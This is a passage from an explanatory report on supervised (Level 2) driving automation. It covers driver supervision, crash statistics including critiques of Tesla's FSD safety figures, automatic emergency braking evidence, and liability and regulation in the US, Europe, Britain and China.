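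These experiments provide less evidence about omission errors, which are the more serious problem for a driver whose car hasn't recognised a stopped van. Many readers in the aneurysm study assumed the AI would catch nearly everything and worried little about what it might miss. Expertise may help less with omission errors because nothing prompts the expert to use it.

### Which of these conditions can a private driver have?

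None of these studies gave professionals and ordinary drivers the same task, so they don't show how large the professionals' advantage is. Pay, training and written rules clearly weren't enough to prevent a lapse in Tempe. The more promising conditions are those in which lapses are caught in time to act, or in which people have knowledge they can use to check the machine.

| Condition | At work | In a private car |
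|---|---|---|
| Someone else watching | An employer can assign a second person | Only if a passenger agrees to watch |
| Immediate alerts for looking away | Yes | Yes |
| A person who follows up repeated lapses | Yes | Rarely |
| Independent emergency braking | Yes | Yes, if the system and the driver leave it on |
| Practice with failures | In a simulator or on a closed course | Seldom available |
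| Limits on time spent supervising | An employer can enforce them | The driver has to choose to stop |
| More time to respond | Usually, in a cruising aircraft | Not in motorway traffic |

Emergency braking is the best supported of the conditions available to a private driver, because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. A modern Level 2 car can also have alerts and better live attention monitoring than Uber's test car had in 2018. The follow-up is harder to reproduce, because a private driver has no supervisor.

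Most drivers have years of driving experience, which should help them recognise a hazard, much as experience helped the radiologists. But that experience rarely includes a failure of the automation, which airlines can simulate for their pilots.

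## Does supervised automation reduce crashes?

Two quantities determine how often a supervised system crashes. One is how often the machine makes a critical error, meaning one that ends in a crash unless somebody steps in. The other is the share of those errors that the driver misses:

crashes = machine's critical errors × share the driver misses

Some invented figures show how they interact:

| Machine's critical errors per million km | Share the driver misses | Crashes per million km |
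|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 10% | 1 |
| 10 | 20% | 2 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |

If the machine's errors fall from 100 to 10 but the driver goes from missing 1% of them to missing 20%, crashes double from one to two. The improvement reduces crashes only if the driver misses less than 10% of the remaining errors. A miss rate of 20% is plausible, given that 28% of the drivers on the Swedish test track hit an object they were looking at, though that was a single staged event.

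Suppose that people driving the same roads manually crash 1.5 times per million km. A system that makes only one critical error in that distance would crash less often even if its driver never intervened. The riskiest system is therefore one that is reliable enough for the driver to stop watching but still makes critical errors more often than manual drivers crash. The formula leaves out crashes that drivers cause by intervening wrongly, as in Katy, where the driver overrode the system with the accelerator.

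### What experiments say about the trade-off

Laboratory studies can measure normal operation and failure separately. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, the same ones Jamieson and Skraaning criticised for relying mostly on students. The researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation. A condition ranked higher if the machine did more within one of the four stages, from acquiring information to acting, or took over a later stage. They correlated the rankings with several outcomes.

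| Outcome | Experiments | Average rank correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved performance while the system worked but worsened it when the system failed. The harm was greatest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this shift, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance was +0.68 in routine operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers argue that people who choose actions themselves keep track of the situation and can carry on when the machine stops. However, only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is much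 less reliable than it looks.

A collision warning is safer than adaptive cruise control (ACC) with lane centring because, with a warning, the driver still decides what to do.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results carry over to complex work. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should derive design principles from studying complex systems instead of predicting performance from a general model. The meta-analysis found no sign that experts differed from novices, but it included too few experts to settle the question. Wickens (2017) defended the trade-off model in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* and argued that simplifying and elaborating the model could answer some doubts about using it in design.

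The participants also faced a failure that was easier to notice than many that drivers face. Their automation broke down completely and they had to resume the task by hand, whereas a car that has failed to recognise a stopped van keeps driving normally. Even an exact measure of the trade-off wouldn't show whether crashes go up or down overall, as crash records do, because that also depends on how often the automation fails.

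### The benefit of automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) backs up a driver who is still steering and controlling the speed, so there is little reason to expect the driver to make more errors.

*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) reviews studies in which automatic emergency braking with forward collision warning cut rear-end crashes by up to half. Systems that steer a drifting car back into its lane have a smaller effect, reducing relevant crashes by about 7% to 12% in US studies.

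Newer insurance data show a similar pattern. CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026) reports a study by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organisation, in which claims for Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023 fell by up to 39% with the bundled features. The Brake Report described another HLDI comparison, of cars from 2017 to 2022. Each collision claim cost about 10% more for cars with a bundle of assistance features, because sensors are expensive to replace, but overall losses were about 5% lower. Those figures imply about 14% fewer claims (0.95 / 1.10 = 0.86).

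The Mazda study provides little evidence about supervision. None of the six bundles includes lane centring (HLDI, 2025). ACC first appears in the second bundle, together with lane departure warning and automatic high beams, so the study can't isolate the effect of ACC.

### Nissans and BMWs with partial automation

HLDI found in 2021 that Nissan Rogues with AEB and collision warning had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without them. Adding ACC or ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, brought no further reduction.

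BMWs showed a reduction of 13% with AEB and collision warning and 25% with ACC as well, and partial automation again added no further reduction. Cicchino found an explanation other than ACC for the larger reduction. BMWs with ACC also had a better version of AEB, which used a camera as well as radar. On some models this version worked at all speeds, while the basic version did not work above 35 mph.

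Insurance claims give only rough evidence on this question, because they don't show what kind of road the car was on and many come from low-speed bumps, when partial automation is rarely in use. Cicchino therefore used police reports from 17 US states between 2013 and 2022. She counted only rear-end and lane-departure crashes, the types that partial automation might prevent, and separated crashes on motorways from those on slow roads.

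The table compares cars that had both partial automation and crash avoidance features with cars that had only the crash avoidance features. A ratio of 0.74 means 26% fewer crashes per mile.

| Crashes | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue, rear-end, motorways | 0.74 | 0.55–1.00 |
| Rogue, rear-end, roads with limits up to 35 mph | 0.57 | 0.41–0.80 |
| Rogue, lane departure, motorways | 0.75 | 0.56–1.00 |
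| Rogue, lane departure, roads with limits up to 35 mph | 0.69 | 0.51–0.93 |
| BMW, lane departure, motorways | 0.89 | 0.68–1.17 |

On motorways, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had a quarter fewer of these crashes than Rogues without it. The reduction was at least as large on slow roads, where few people use the system and its lane centring works only behind another vehicle below 37 mph. Something else about these cars or their owners must therefore explain at least part of the difference.

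Headlights may be one such factor. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better of two headlight packages, and the difference in lane-departure crashes was larger in the dark. But better headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%, according to IIHS (2024), while the Rogues with partial automation had 43% fewer lane-departure crashes on dark motorways. People who paid extra for the system may also drive differently.

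The comparison with slow roads doesn't rule out a benefit, because Cicchino knew how far the cars had travelled but not on which roads. If owners with ProPILOT Assist did more of their driving on motorways, they would have more motorway crashes and fewer slow-road crashes per mile of total driving. Her method would then understate a real benefit on motorways and show a false one on slow roads.

Moderate effects in either direction would also be hard to detect in these studies. They compare cars with and without the system, regardless of whether drivers switched it on. In an earlier trial, Volvo drivers had theirs on for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version. If a system is on for 20% of the miles and prevents 30% of the relevant crashes while it is on, the total falls by only 6%. The Rogues with partial automation had 69 lane-departure crashes on motorways,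 and chance alone can shift a count of that size by almost a quarter, so a 6% rise or fall would be hard to see.

The same arithmetic is a reason to doubt the apparent 25% reduction. A system used for 20% of driving would cut the total by only about 20%, even if it prevented every relevant crash while it was on.

IIHS president David Harkey compared partial automation to conveniences such as power windows and heated seats. On these data, the comparison fairly describes what carmakers have demonstrated, but the evidence is too weak to show that the systems have no effect on crashes. The systems studied were also early designs. Cicchino cites a study that found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between GM cars with and without Super Cruise.

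Supervised automation can't reduce total crashes by much. In 2021, only 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States were of the relevant types and happened on interstate motorways. A system in use half the time could prevent at most half of these, or 3% of all police-reported crashes, and AEB would already have prevented some of those.

### How Tesla arrives at its figures

Other carmakers make more modest claims. GM said that Super Cruise is meant to enhance driving and is not a safety feature, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024). Nissan warned on its web page that ProPILOT Assist "cannot prevent collisions", as Land Line noted.

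Tesla claims a large safety benefit for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. According to Electrek, Tesla's safety page in 2026 listed one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (Drive Tesla Canada, 2026) also includes Tesla's figures for its own cars driven manually. The size of the benefit depends mainly on the comparison group.

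| FSD compared with | Miles per major collision | FSD's apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The US average | 660,000 | 8.0 times |
| Manually driven Teslas without active safety features | 855,000 | 6.2 times |
| Manually driven Teslas with active safety features | 2.2 million | 2.4 times |

Active safety features include automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. The Teslas without them are mainly early cars, so the second row partly compares new cars with old ones. Only the third row comes close to showing what happens when the owner of a modern Tesla switches FSD on.

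Another problem with the US average is that it counts crashes by a different standard. Tesla counts a major collision in its own cars when an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. For the US average, it counts every vehicle in a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed, so a car with a scraped bumper can count if the other car was towed. Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter pointing out that Tesla could have used a federal category for airbag deployments instead. Reuters concluded that Tesla's statistics were inflated about threefold, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats*.

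Tesla estimated part of the national "average" using data from its own cars. The federal sources didn't separate highways from other roads in the same way Tesla did, so Tesla divided the national figure in the same proportions as its own manually driven fleet. It estimated the national rate of minor collisions in a similar way.

Critics of Tesla can make mismatched comparisons too. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had crashed 14 times in an estimated 800,000 miles, about four times the minor-collision rate that Tesla gives for the average American driver. But Tesla counts a minor collision only if the impact changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h, and the 14 crashes may include lighter ones. The robotaxis also drove only in a city.

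### Adjusting for roads, and what remains

People use FSD more on highways, where all cars crash less per mile. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, which it prepared to support European approval, makes it possible to correct for this. The figures below cover North America from January to October 2025. "Manual" means Teslas with active safety features.

| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD: major collisions per million miles | Manual: major collisions per million miles |
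|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |

Before any correction for road type, the major-collision rate in manual driving is 2.5 times the rate with FSD. FSD had 382 major collisions in 1.91 billion miles. At the manual rates for each type of road, the same miles would have produced about 752, or 2.0 times as many. If FSD had the manual drivers' mix of roads, the ratio would be 1.9. According to Cicchino, an earlier study of Tesla's Autopilot by Noah Goodall similarly found that crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported once he adjusted for motorway driving.

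FSD may not be the cause of the twofold advantage. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison doesn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was. Koopman argued in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that FSD is probably used for easier miles, citing reports that it switches off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers.

Suppose, using invented figures, that easy highway miles produce 0.1 major collisions per million and hard ones 0.4, whether FSD or a person is driving. If 90% of FSD miles but only 60% of manual miles are easy, the rates are 0.13 for FSD and 0.22 for manual driving. The manual rate would be 1.7 times the FSD rate even though FSD had no effect on safety. That ratio is close to the 1.8 in Tesla's highway data. Nobody outside Tesla knows whether the real difference in conditions is that large.

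The drivers and cars differ as well. Owners who use FSD a lot may be more or less careful than other owners. The FSD figures come only from cars with Tesla's newer computer, Hardware 4, while Tesla describes no such restriction for the manual group.

Two other common objections matter less for this particular comparison:

- Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the last five seconds, while US regulators use 30 seconds. Some drivers need longer than five seconds to recover a situation that the car has got them into. But to erase the twofold difference, the shorter window would have to leave out about 370 crashes, nearly as many as it includes.
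- A severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. Koopman knew of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received no data. This makes Teslas look better against the US average, but it affects manually driven Teslas too, so it should partly cancel out when the comparison is between Teslas.

Koopman concluded that the November 2025 version of the report was no use for judging FSD's practical safety. The later data, which divide roads more finely, make it hard to believe that drivers using FSD have several times as many major collisions as they would on the same roads without it. FSD could still make driving somewhat more dangerous, though, and the data don't show that it makes driving safer. Tesla says it spent several months validating the data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. That should reduce counting errors, but it can't remove the differences between trips driven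 with FSD and trips driven without it.

Tesla's first European figures compared FSD with manually driven Teslas in the same five EU countries from April to July 2026, according to zecar, which advised caution until someone else verifies them. A later set runs to 24 August and includes about 70,000 users, EVwire reported. Using the same countries and dates avoids the problem of comparing FSD with the US average, but drivers still chose when to switch FSD on.

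### Steadier gaps and less tired drivers

One good reason to expect some benefit is that ACC keeps a longer gap than many people do. If two cars travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the one behind avoids a collision as long as its gap in seconds is longer than its delay in braking. A driver who follows at 0.8 seconds and takes 1.2 seconds to brake will hit the car in front. At ACC's 1.5 seconds, the same driver has 0.3 seconds to spare.

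Cicchino cites simulator and road studies in which drivers using ACC kept longer gaps and tailgated, braked hard and changed lanes less often. In a field study of Cadillac drivers, hard braking was also less common with Super Cruise on than with manual driving or ACC alone. Because the field study compared driving under similar conditions, it is better evidence than a simple comparison of trips, but hard braking is only an indirect measure of crash risk.

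Tesla reports that AEB activates 74% to 84% less often with FSD than in manual driving, and fewer emergencies should mean fewer crashes. However, AEB can't activate for something that the car hasn't recognised. It didn't activate in the Philadelphia crash, so a count of activations would have missed that emergency. Activation counts are therefore a good measure only for hazards that the car detects, which are not the ones that most need a supervisor.

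The evidence on driver fatigue is mixed. Tesla's cars detected 0.44 signs of fatigue per 1,000 highway miles with FSD and 1.34 in manual driving. Night driving could account for some of the difference, because Tesla doesn't control for time of day. The University of Utah's field study, which had control conditions, found no effect. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that results on workload are also mixed. Some studies found that partial automation led to an unsuitable level of workload, and others found about the same level as in manual driving.

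Independent researchers can't easily settle the question by recording more drivers. The largest field study of Level 2 driving described earlier covered 216,585 miles, in which one would expect only 0.04 major collisions at a rate of 0.2 per million miles. Detecting a 20% difference reliably would take roughly 1.8 billion miles with the system on and as many with it off. Only carmakers record that much driving. They could compare crash rates with the system on and off for the same owners on the same roads at the same times of day, or ask volunteers to leave the system off in randomly chosen weeks, and let outside researchers check the results.

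## Who is held responsible for supervision, and what do regulators require?

When a Level 2 car speeds or runs a red light, the law generally holds the person in the driver's seat responsible, even if the car was steering. After a crash, the carmaker may also have to pay damages if a defect contributed. Regulators can also require carmakers to design their cars so that drivers are more likely to supervise them well. European regulators have done much more of this than American ones.

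### How the duty changes with the level of automation

| SAE level | Who is responsible for how the car drives |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Driver, and the carmaker if a defect contributed |
| 3 | Varies by country |
| 4 and 5 | Mainly the company that makes or operates it |

A crash in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026 illustrates the rule for Level 2. A Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reported that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on, though they had not confirmed that the system was active. The California Highway Patrol said that driver assistance does not relieve drivers of responsibility, so his account would not excuse him even if it were true.

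Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let drivers of Level 3 cars turn their attention away from traffic if they stay ready to take over. They must take over when the system prompts them, and also when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer be used as intended. A burst tyre would probably count, but it is less clear what else should be obvious to a driver who is lawfully reading emails.

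Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car qualifies as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it in order to intervene. Level 2 cars can't qualify because they need that monitoring. When an approved system is driving, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives. The company behind the system is responsible for that instead. The user must still respond to a request to take over, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts. The government has been aiming to put the full scheme into effect in 2027.

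Under the 2022 rules for automated cars in Shenzhen, China, if a car with a driver is at fault in a crash, the driver pays the victims first. If a defect caused the crash, the driver can then seek the money from the manufacturer. Victims therefore don't have to prove a fault in the software, though the driver may have to prove one to recover the money.

### Does this blame the wrong person?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people often blame the human operator for failures of a system that the operator barely controlled. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Her examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447.

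The San Antonio crash fits her argument. Ford decided how ACC treated stationary vehicles and when the car would alert the driver, who had no say in either. Carmakers also know from decades of research that some drivers will stop watching, even if they can't tell which ones.

The argument for holding the driver responsible is that he accepted the job of supervising. He chose to switch the system on, enjoyed the convenience, and could have braked or switched it off at any time, while the driver of the stopped Honda had not agreed to any of this. Drivers would also have less reason to watch if responsibility passed to the carmaker whenever the automation was on, and the experiments on accountability suggest that this can affect how well people supervise.

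I would give this reply considerable weight when a driver picks up a phone, but much less when the driver is watching the road and misjudges what the car will do.

 

Acceptance also covers only what the driver knew. A buyer who agrees to "watch the road" hasn't knowingly agreed to be the only safeguard against hitting stopped vehicles when driving above 65 mph, because Ford's manual didn't mention that limit.

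A court can find both the driver and the carmaker careless, the driver for looking at a screen and the carmaker for letting a 0.2-second glance reset the alert. It can also ask who could have prevented the crash most cheaply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a better timer costs $4 per car and prevents one death for every 250,000 cars. That is $1 million per death prevented, far below the roughly $13 million at which the US Department of Transportation values preventing a death. On those figures, the carmaker should fit the timer even if its customers are careless.

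### What US rules leave out

The United States has no federal performance standard for partial automation or for driver monitoring. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against existing standards, and NHTSA can seek a recall if it finds a safety defect. The Department of Transportation has published four versions of its automated vehicle policy, but according to the NTSB they cover only Levels 3 to 5, which leaves out the partial automation (Level 2) that a driver must supervise constantly.

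From September 2029, a standard will require most new cars to have automatic emergency braking (AEB) that avoids hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, AEB only has to activate, with no minimum reduction in speed.

Braking too late to avoid a crash could still save lives. The NTSB calculated that a car braking hard from 62 mph must start at least 146 feet from a stopped vehicle to avoid it. A car at 74 mph that started braking at the same distance would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph. In a study the board cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end crash is about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. But the new standard doesn't guarantee that AEB will activate that early at 74 mph.

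### The NTSB's recommendations of March 2026

The NTSB investigates crashes but can't make rules. After the two BlueCruise crashes, the board issued six new recommendations.

| Addressed to | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for Level 2 design, including maximum speeds, ways to keep drivers involved, and the use of AEB, speed assistance and driver monitoring together |
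| NHTSA | Require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes |
| NHTSA | Require new Level 2 cars to record whether the system was available and on, the alerts it gave and any faults |
| NHTSA | Require driver monitoring that adds up short glances away, distinguishes the road from a phone held in front of it, and gives timely alerts |
| Ford | Make the same improvements to driver monitoring in new vehicles |
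| Ford | Require AEB to be on during BlueCruise, and limit speeding according to the road, the traffic and what the system can handle |

The two recommendations about crash data respond to large gaps. Nine carmakers each reported fewer than ten Level 2 crashes while Tesla reported 2,439. Yet a group of manufacturers that represents 80% of the US fleet and excludes Tesla fitted lane centring to 54% of its model-year 2023 cars. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's database probably misses many crashes.

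NHTSA can't fix this just by asking for more reports, because a car may not have recorded what investigators need. In 2024 it extended the period that event data recorders must cover from 5 to 20 seconds before a crash, but it didn't require them to store anything about Level 2 systems. It had planned to consider such a requirement but dropped the plan in 2025. The European Union already requires recorders in new cars to capture the state of safety systems, including ACC and automatic steering.

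The NTSB had asked for better automation data in 2017. It was so dissatisfied with the lack of progress that it classified the response to its new recommendation on recording as "unacceptable" the day it issued the recommendation. It was less critical on driver monitoring, where NHTSA has continued its research and told the board it could develop a standard without SAE International, which had shown little interest in helping.

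NHTSA said that it would review the recommendations and that it had three investigations into BlueCruise pending, according to CBT News. Ford also promised to consider the recommendations, and its statement to CarPro called alcohol impairment "a key factor in these incidents." The Ford driver in Philadelphia was impaired by alcohol, but in San Antonio only the stopped car's driver was known to have been drinking. The board concluded that both crashes would still have happened with an updated version of BlueCruise, CBT News reported.

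### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA has relied on its power over defects in regulating Tesla. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that made the alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

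In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, citing crashes in cars that had received the update. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. The recall alone is therefore poor evidence that the problem was solved, although opening an inquiry is not a finding that the remedy failed.

### The investigations into Full Self-Driving

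Two later investigations concern FSD.

| | Low visibility | Traffic violations |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | October 2025 |
| Cars covered | 3,203,754 | About 2.88 million |
| Incidents | Nine crashes, one of them fatal | 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 people injured |
| Main concern | Late or missing warnings when the cameras can't see well | Running red lights and driving in the wrong direction |

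NHTSA upgraded the low-visibility investigation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. An engineering analysis usually comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, though NHTSA can also close the case.

FSD relies only on cameras, which sun glare, fog and dust can impair. Tesla therefore added software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either didn't detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, and concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also described limits in its data that NHTSA believes could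 have led the company to under-report such crashes.

In July, NHTSA demanded more information in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which suggests that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was up to them to intervene. The agency asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and switch off. It also asked for the miles driven in each mode, which could clarify comparisons that Tesla's safety figures leave uncertain, and for material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

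NHTSA's request also covered marketing. The agency listed 15 statements by Tesla and Elon Musk and asked whether each implied more automation than the system provides, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). It also asked about a 2024 change that turned the poor-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. Tesla had until 12 August to reply or face fines of up to $27,874 a day.

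In this case, NHTSA is treating a missing warning as a possible defect, which could matter for carmakers other than Tesla. A carmaker might argue that a missing warning is never a defect, because a Level 2 driver is supposed to notice hazards without being told. NHTSA's approach seems right for faults that the driver can't see. For example, a driver can see fog but can't tell how much of the road the cameras no longer detect.

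In its traffic-violation investigation, NHTSA said that FSD "induced vehicle behavior that violated traffic safety laws", according to Reuters' *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. 新华社's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) reports six crashes in which a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle, four of which injured people. The driver is legally responsible for running the light, but may have little time to prevent it. If a car travelling at 15 m/s is 20 m from the line when the driver realises that it isn't going to stop, it will cross the line in 1.3 seconds, about half the average takeover time in the simulator studies.

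### Europe and China

UN Regulation 171, which took effect in 2024, sets rules for Level 2 systems in the countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged and warn a driver who looks away for too long, normally within five seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the warnings must become stronger, and eventually the car must stop. Carmakers must also not mislead customers about what the system can do.

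Ford used the same five-second limit, so the regulation is not especially strict about a single long look. A separate EU rule requires new cars to warn distracted drivers whether or not automation is on. It has applied to new models since 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026. Above 50 km/h, the warning must come after about three and a half seconds.

Some of FSD's functions did not fit the existing rules, so Tesla used an EU procedure for new technology. A national authority can grant provisional approval if the carmaker shows that the technology is at least as safe as the rules require. Until the member states vote on approval for the whole EU, the provisional approval applies only in that country and any others that choose to recognise it. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026 as a system that the driver must supervise.

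Denmark and Belgium are among the countries that have since given provisional approval, and an EU vote could come in December, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*. In tests in Belgium and Denmark, the cars sometimes had trouble with speed limits and road signs, and one drove onto a cycle path in Copenhagen. A European driver would have to catch errors like these, though the incidents don't show how often they happen.

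China has combined trials of Level 3 systems with tighter control of Level 2. In April 2025, after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car, the industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their systems could do or use terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertisements. It also restricted the testing of unfinished software on customers. In September 2025 it published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 that included driver monitoring and was planned to take effect in 2027.

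### How a jury divided the blame

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami had to decide how much blame belonged to a driver who had stopped watching the road. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and the car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

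Tesla blamed McGee alone. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had oversold it. In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for the victims | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% share | About $43 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | About $243 million |

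Punitive damages, which didn't depend on Tesla's share of the fault, therefore made up more than four-fifths of what it was ordered to pay. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said after the trial that it would appeal, so a higher court could still change the result.

The verdict doesn't bind other juries, and Tesla won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023. But it shows that a driver's admitted carelessness may not protect the carmaker. It is also a partial answer to Elish, since the jury put most of the blame for the crash on the driver, but not all of it.

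### California and the names

In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The department did not have to prove that the marketing had caused a crash. In December 2025, an administrative judge agreed that the names were misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to change its marketing before any suspension of sales.

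In February 2026, the department said that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and that it would not suspend the company's licences. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". The addition makes clear that the driver must supervise the car, but "Full Self-Driving" still describes a car that drives itself.
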